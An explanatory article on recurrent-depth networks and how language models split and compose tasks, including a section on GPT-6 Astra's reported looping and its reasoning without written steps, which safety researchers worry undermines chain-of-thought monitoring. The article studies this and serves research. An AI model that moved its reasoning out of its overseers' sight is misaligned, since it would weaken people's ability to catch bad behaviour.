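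The team's other experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from training. In one, they changed how the network processed each batch, the set of examples it learns from before each adjustment of its weights. Accuracy on the harder Game of Life tests fell from 63% to 38% when they split each batch of 8,192 examples into four groups of 2,048 and added up the results, a common way to save memory that should make little difference. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained HRM, TRM and URM in batches of only 768, so TRM's 7% may partly reflect the batch size. It can't be the whole explanation, because URM scored 55% with the same batch size.

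The other experiment used an arithmetic puzzle in which the network has to fill in missing operators. Given the numbers 3, 4 and 5 in order and the result 35, for example, it should find (3 + 4) × 5. The team trained eight copies of the same network that differed only in how many of the last updates to the network's state were taken into account during training. On puzzles with larger results than any in training, the copies' final scores ranged from 8% to 71%, although all eight did the same amount of computation when answering. The best score came from a number of updates in the middle of the range tested.

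Shakhvalieva and colleagues also limit how far the state can move in one update. If F proposes a change more than 0.7 times as large as the state, the network scales it down to that limit. A learned gate then decides how much of the change to apply, and the network rescales the result to a standard size. These steps partly make up for the missing restatement because they stop the state from drifting without limit, but they can't remove a small error as rounding can. On the Game of Life, adding the gate and several other stabilising measures raised the average score only from 62% to 66%, but it reduced the standard deviation between training runs from 3.3 percentage points to 0.1.

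### Ten steps further

The model seems to handle more steps than it practised. For each starting board, it was trained on the early steps, then tested on boards 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps beyond the last one covered. At the best point in one training run, accuracy was 66.0% within the training range and 65.9% ten steps beyond it. (By the end of the run, both had fallen to about 64%.) Accuracy was 65.4% on starting boards the model had never seen, so memorised boards can't explain the scores.

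The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the training limit is different for each board. Suppose training covered one board up to step 4 and another up to step 30. The hardest test question about the first board is about step 14, which the model has already practised on the second. The test shows that the model can answer for new combinations of board and step number, but not necessarily that it can run for longer than it did in training.

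Boards that stop changing could make the test easier still. On a 2 × 2 board without joined edges, every starting position settles after one step. If three or four cells start alive, all four end up alive, and otherwise the board ends up empty. A network that learns this can answer correctly for any k without applying the rule k times. Larger boards take longer to settle, but many end up empty, frozen or switching between two patterns. After that, the only thing about k that can matter is whether it is odd or even.

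Shakhvalieva and colleagues stopped generating a board's history when the board became empty, began to repeat or reached 50 steps. They don't say whether questions about the board ten steps ahead can cover steps after that point. If they can, many of the answers are boards that had already settled, and the ten extra steps add no difficulty. If they can't, the questions only involve boards that stay active for a long time, which should be harder than average for a network that works through the steps.

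Either way, the flat scores are hard to explain if the model applies the rule step by step and sometimes makes a mistake. With an error rate of 1% per step, ten more steps would lower its accuracy from 66% to about 60%. A model that had learned the rule exactly would not lose accuracy, but it should also get nearly every board right rather than two thirds of them.

A better explanation is that the model solves certain kinds of board and fails on others, whatever the value of k. At the end of the same run, it got 64% of boards completely right but only 76% of individual symbols. If all the boards were the same size, this would mean it got only about a third of the symbols right on the failed boards, which is worse than guessing. The failed boards are therefore probably larger than average as well as badly wrong. Small boards also settle sooner, so size and settling are hard to separate without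 scores for each kind of board, which the paper does not give.

The model also gains almost nothing from later attempts. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points over the first few, then stayed flat or fell slightly through the 24th. This could mean that the model guesses early, which scoring every attempt encourages. But one attempt applies 48 layers, which would be enough for 16 steps at three layers per step, so a model that followed the rule might also finish most boards in the first few attempts. Reporting accuracy separately for each step k, on boards still changing at that step, would distinguish these explanations.

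This model may have learned several steps because of a similarity with Fan and colleagues' experiment. Its training examples never include intermediate boards, but the same starting board appears with different values of k, so the board after three steps can be the target of one example and the board after four steps the target of another. Springer and Kenyon's networks, which mostly failed at three steps or more, were each trained on only one value of k.

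### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). It alarmed many safety researchers, because companies read models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and reasoning inside a loop leaves no text to read.

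Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". That depth limits how much sequential work Astra can do before it writes a token. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that the model loops. But the statement would also be true of a model that doesn't loop and has up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

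Accounts differ on whether the looping is confirmed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, states it as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. In December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. The number of rounds is guesswork, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four. Astra still writes out chains of thought, so any looping happens before each token and does not replace the written reasoning.

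There is better evidence about what Astra can do without writing. An informal test compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions, most of which chain several facts. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. One family of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a capital city's airport, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

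| How the question identifies the city | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river identified through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm identified as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The number of steps includes counting the letters. Across all the questions, the tester put Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops, some involving fairly obscure facts, and Sol's at two to three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. For comparison, every model Greenblatt tested in January was at or near chance on chains of four facts.

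Astra might skip some of the steps, since few airports are named after inventors and a model could guess the inventor without working out the river or the city. But if Astra relied on that shortcut, its accuracy should not have fallen from 100% to 20% as the question identified the city less directly. The drop also makes hidden written reasoning less likely, since these questions are easy for a model that can write down its steps. Both models always failed to decode a short coded message, which takes many small operations on letters.

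The percentages are rough, with 20 or 50 answers per question, and one person wrote all the questions. They are still good evidence of a large difference between the two models, but they don't directly show what causes it.

### Looping or better pretraining?

OpenAI's own explanation puts more weight on pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports that a model's ability to reason without writing improves as perplexity falls, and also with some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI models can do comes from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and that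 other methods mainly make use of what they learned there.

The longer record supports this. Ward and colleagues found that the length of questions models can answer without written reasoning has doubled yearly, and this trend started long before any leading model was reported to loop. Gemini 3 Pro also improved on two-hop questions without any report that it loops. Something other than looping must have produced most of these gains. Better pretraining is the obvious candidate, though models also gained layers over this period.

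Astra does not fit the trend as easily. Early estimates suggest that it can answer questions that take people about 30 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken more than three years. The informal tester at first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, but dropped this as the main explanation after Astra did well on newly written questions. The new questions were about chains of facts, but the 30-minute figure comes largely from mathematics, so they don't rule out some contamination in the mathematics results.

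Depth could account for a good part of the jump. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports an estimate from time-horizon research that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of question it can answer. By that estimate, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six, since doubling is about 2.6 successive increases by a factor of 1.3. The post gives the exact figure with little confidence and predicts that repeated layers will help less than new ones. Pachocki's statement also compares Astra with GPT-4, not with its predecessor Sol, so Astra may be much deeper than Sol or hardly deeper at all.

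Looping offers a specific mechanism for following chains of facts. A second round can take the result of one lookup back to the early layers, where a model may store the next fact, and can carry much more information than a single token would. Sharing layers had this effect in the small networks of the two-hop experiments. Lower perplexity shows that a model has learned more from text, but not what inside the model allows two further lookups in the same pass. Better pretraining could allow them by giving later layers usable copies of more facts, though nobody has shown that this happened in Astra.

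The explanations also overlap, because looping can lower perplexity for a given amount of training computation. *SMELT* (2026), which matched looped and ordinary models on computation and number of weights, estimates that looping reaches the same prediction error with about 7% to 18% less training computation. If Astra loops, some of its improvement in perplexity may therefore come from the loop. A strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning also doesn't rule out a further effect of looping, since Saunshi and colleagues' looped models reasoned better than their text prediction would suggest. draganover similarly argues that perplexity drives the trend and that changes such as looping can add to it.

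On this evidence, better pretraining is probably the main cause of the gains since 2019. Looping plausibly contributed to Astra's jump, but this is unproven. OpenAI could test it by training two models to the same perplexity on the same data, one looped and one with the same number of separate layers, then asking both the questions about chained facts. If the looped model followed longer chains, the likely reason would be that it reuses layers. If the two did equally well, depth and pretraining would be enough to explain the result.

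## Can a model learn to split a task for itself?

Language models can learn to split tasks for themselves to some extent. They can learn to apply known steps in sequence, and to reuse a familiar way of splitting a task on longer inputs and new subjects. They usually learn this by practising combined tasks, and rarely by practising single steps. There is much less evidence that a model can work out a new split when neither its prompt nor its training suggests one.

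### Who did the combining?

Suppose a program asks a model for f(00), using the two-bit tables from the first section, and then asks for g of that answer. The result is the right value of g(f(00)), but the model has only looked up two entries. The program set the order of the steps and put the first answer into the second question. The result therefore shows that the model can do each step, but not whether it can combine them. The same objection applies to the harness that solved a million-move Tower of Hanoi, because people divided the puzzle and wrote the strategy.

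The model and the program together do solve the task, which is enough for anyone who just wants the answer. This is evidence of what a system can do when somebody has already found a way to split the task, but not that the model would combine its knowledge on a task nobody had prepared for. How strongly an experiment supports the claim about the model depends on who chose the steps, and people can choose them long before the test by writing the training examples.

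### Steps that people choose

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 38 and 45, a model would write that 8 + 5 gives 3 with a carry of 1, then that 3 + 4 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 83. The training set contained 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models trained without the written steps failed completely, while larger models did better than smaller ones when trained with the steps.

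The models wrote out every step but did not choose the steps, because every training example used the same school method. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that designing the steps by hand for each new task is not ideal, so they turned to Python programs, whose text already determines the steps. The model wrote out each line in the order the program would run it, along with the current value of every variable. On simple generated programs, a fine-tuned model got 41.5% of the outputs right this way, compared with 20% when it predicted the output directly. The same format could be used for many tasks, but each task still came with a program that specified the steps.

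Least-to-most prompting needs no training. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first showed a model a few examples of problems broken into simpler ones, and had it break up a new problem in the same way. The model then solved the parts in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next part. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "cat, dog, bird" gives "tgd". The model first solves "cat, dog", gets "tg", and adds "d". The examples in the prompt had only two or three words:

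| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 84% | 94% |
| 8 | 50% | 83% |
| 12 | 32% | 74% |

The model split the lists perfectly at every length. Most of its errors came from dropping or repeating a letter when it joined the results.

The method did even better on SCAN's test with longer action sequences, where Lake and Baroni's best network had scored 20.8%. A version of GPT-3 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with an ordinary chain of thought. Both prompts contained the same 14 examples of how to translate commands, so splitting the commands accounts for the difference. But Zhou and colleagues in effect gave the model the grammar to apply, because they wrote those examples to cover everything SCAN commands can mean and wrote eight more to show how to break commands up.

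On school mathematics problems, where the right split is less obvious, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. But when people wrote the split, the model could solve nearly all the problems it had previously failed. This is good evidence for the objection, since finding the split may be most of the difficulty in hard problems. People may have needed several tries to find a split that worked, though, so "nearly all" may overstate the model's ability. Splitting also transferred badly between subjects. A prompt that showed how to split mathematics problems did not help with questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

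### A harness that the model steers

Zhang and colleagues let the model write the code that splits the task. Their harness, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps a long text outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The main model receives the question and writes code that can search the text, cut it up and call a language model on any piece. The results can also stay in variables, so the main model reads only what its code prints.

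Suppose a model trained to count the spam in 1,000 messages is given 10,000. It may have learned to write code that splits the text into batches of 50, has a language model label each batch, and adds up the labels. The same code now makes 200 calls instead of 20, but no call is longer than before. A model that reads all the messages at once gets an input ten times as long as any it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues describe the split task as locally in-distribution, meaning that each call receives an input the model can handle reliably even though the task as a whole is new.

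To test the idea, they trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They compared four setups. In the first, the model had no harness and read the whole text. The second used Pi, a harness for coding agents that can delegate work but keeps its whole history in the prompt. The third, based on a harness called CodeAct, kept the text outside the prompt and let the model write code, but the code could not call a language model. The fourth was the RLM, where they applied the training signal only to what the main model wrote.

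With the RLM, scores on the long versions rose almost in step with scores on the short ones. The model without a harness often scored higher on the short versions, but less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. On tasks that code alone can solve, such as following links through a graph, improvements with CodeAct also carried over well. The RLM's advantage was clearest when the model had to judge each item, for example to decide what kind of question it was. With Pi, the model learned to split tasks in ways that worked only on short texts, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

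The RLM also did best when the subject changed. After training on sorting general questions into types, it did well on spam messages. Training on finding texts in a similar style helped it to find similar mathematics problems, and training on opinions in tweets helped it to find errors in chatbot transcripts. However, the researchers had picked two tasks in each pair that suit the same split, so the model had to recognise that a familiar split applied, which is easier than finding a new one. In a small experiment, Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, found no sign that the model would also apply a familiar split where it does not fit.

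A harder test used eight benchmarks that do not obviously share a split with the training tasks. These are the average scores:

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM, supervised training on solved synthetic tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

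Before any training, the harness helped the stronger model a great deal but made the weaker model worse. Training on the short tasks raised the weaker model's performance only to where it had been without a harness, and cut the share of tasks in which it delegated from 50% to 36%. A model evidently has to be fairly capable before it can use a harness well.

The synthetic tasks came from Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model. It studied sample data for each benchmark, worked out a program that would solve it, and wrote practice tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For the last row, the team also gave that program as a hint when generating the solutions that Qwen3.8-27B learned to imitate. A form of the objection therefore still applies, because Opus chose the splits before training, although the trained model, RLM-27B, now applies them to new texts without help. The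 rise from 46.1 to 52.9 came without hints, but Opus had still built the practice tasks around splits it had already found.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether RLM-27B could combine whole tasks. They picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, with each answer unlocking the next task. If chaining made no difference, the model would finish about 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the chains. It finished 55%, working through all four tasks in one long history. Hinting that it should hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47%, while training it on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. A model that has learned to split each task may still need separate practice at combining tasks.

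### Rewarding compositions

A model can also act as its own harness by writing each intermediate result in its chain of thought. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do this. It uses 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes vowels and another appends a string's mirror image, so applying them in that order changes "lion" to "ln" and then to "lnnl".

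Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. It saw the definitions and wrote out its working, and the team then trained it on the correct answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model saw only names and inputs and earned a reward if the final string was right. The functions in the test compositions had not appeared in the second stage, so the model had never practised combining them:

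| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on its own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model rewarded on pairs also solved about 15% of four-function problems, up from 1%. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If so, the starting model should catch up when given many tries. It did on easy problems, but on five-function problems the rewarded model's lead (after training on single functions as well as pairs) grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with roughly a thousand.

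The second stage also changed the kinds of mistake the model made. Before it, most wrong answers to three-function problems applied only one of the functions, and many others got the nesting wrong. After training on pairs, the model never applied just one function, and its main mistake was computing a single function incorrectly. Those mistakes become more likely as a chain continues, because several of the functions make the string longer. This may be why accuracy fell faster than it would if the model had the same success rate on every function. At a constant rate, 64% accuracy on two functions implies 80% on each and 51% on three.

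The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string compositions, it solved 35% without further practice at Countdown. A model that had the string training but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

In the string task, however, a prompt such as func_2(func_16(x)) already states the steps and their order, so the model learned to carry out a plan and did not have to find one. Llama must also have seen many nested function calls in pretraining. The first stage, with over 100,000 examples of single functions, may have taught it to expect only one function per prompt, in which case part of the later gain came from recovering an ability it already had.

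Others have found similar effects. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined real mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training on chains of two raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three to 69%, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on separate problems. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned single skills first and then had reinforcement learning on compositions scored 37% in the hardest setting, compared with 10% for supervised training on compositions.

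*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) examined why rewards work better than imitating correct answers, using a small transformer that rewrites strings of symbols, a task in which every step could be checked. Training the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off and the model produced many invalid shortcuts. With reinforcement learning, the model concentrated on valid combinations of steps and reused them. A model that imitates only its correct answers also imitates those it reached through invalid steps, and it gets no signal from its failures.

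### Nothing to reward

Yuan and colleagues' success seems to conflict with *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve*, the two negative results in the first section. The conflict with *OMEGA* is easy to resolve, because that study rewarded only single skills, and the same training also failed for Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Yu He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared practice on single data-structure operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one, with practice on sequences of operations. Practice on sequences improved performance on both, but practice on single operations did little for sequences. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise finds that adding missing skills back into training one at a time does not prepare a model for deeper compositions.

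*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Its models had to write a program that turns the first coloured grid of each pair into the second. After supervised training on programs with one operation, reinforcement learning produced no correct programs with two. Given 250 worked two-operation examples, a model solved 33.6% of such problems within 64 tries. Reinforcement learning then raised this rate slightly but did not extend the ability to problems with three or four operations.

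The examples helped only if they needed two operations. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, a single operation in this language. A model can use that shortcut to learn the example without composing anything. With the same care taken over the grid pairs, an 8-billion-weight model solved 18.3% of problems after training on two-operation programs without shortcuts, and 0.6% after training on programs with shortcuts.

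The difference from Yuan and colleagues' results may be due to how often the model succeeds by chance, because reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reward. If a model solves a composition 1% of the time and gets 16 tries, it will succeed at least once on about 15% of problems. If it succeeds once in 100,000 tries, it will do so on about one problem in 6,000. Yuan and colleagues' prompts named the functions, so the model sometimes got a pair right before any practice. Ma and Anand's models had to find the operations among 119, which allow about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples. This would also explain why learning to handle pairs extended to longer chains in Yuan and colleagues' study but not in Ma and Anand's, since extra length makes a plan much harder to find but only a little harder to follow.

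*Select and Improve* is harder to explain this way, because its prompts also set out the parts in order, yet the model still had to see worked two-part chains first. Too few early successes could be the cause there as well. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They combined a model's own answers to the parts into answers to harder problems, then trained the model on those combined answers. Even when the combined answers were imperfect, a short round of this training could get reinforcement learning started on tasks where the model otherwise rarely succeeded.

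### Tasks that resist splitting

When nobody knows the steps in advance, a model has to search for them. In Countdown, for example, the player has to decide which numbers to combine first. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning helped models generalise to more numbers and to new shapes of expression. The models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), perhaps because a model that writes from left to right must choose the first number before working out the rest. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier work where reinforcement learning mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew, but they still failed on unfamiliar problems because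 they planned poorly.

A split that looks right can also produce errors where the parts join, even if the model solves each part correctly. If a model adds 27 and 15 by adding the tens and the units separately and writing the results side by side, it gets 3 and 12, and so answers 312 instead of 42. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, errors of this kind stopped a small model from improving. When they discarded the training sums in which a carry crossed the join, the model, which had started with numbers of three to seven digits, learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits. It also learned to add numbers whose carries did cross the join, probably because it had practised carrying within the parts.

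The same remedy failed on another task, finding the longest run of one symbol. The longest runs in "aabbb" and "bbcdd" have three and two letters, but joining the strings creates a run of five. Discarding such cases left no examples of runs longer than those in the parts. Accuracy fell to almost zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the parts. Errors in the parts also reduce accuracy on the whole task. When the task was to find a route through a series of rooms, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 81% for 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 80% averaged only 19%.

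Other tasks need several earlier results at once. He, Li and colleagues tested this with segment trees, which store a summary, such as a total, for a whole list, each half, each quarter and so on. To build one, a model has to return to results from separate branches and combine them. Models trained only on the individual operations were nearly perfect at those, but their accuracy on whole trees soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. Training on whole trees helped a lot, though accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

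The intermediate state can also be too large to write down. When Nye and colleagues moved on to Python programs written by people, only 212 of their 500 test problems had step-by-step traces short enough for the model to write. Current models can write far more, but some tasks exceed any fixed limit. For example, comparing every pair among 10,000 records gives about 50 million results. A harness like the RLM can store these in a variable, but the model must still write code to select the ones it needs without reading them all. When the state has no exact short form, the model must select what to keep, as Dong and Mengaldo's forecasting network did by feeding back a learned summary of each week's weather.
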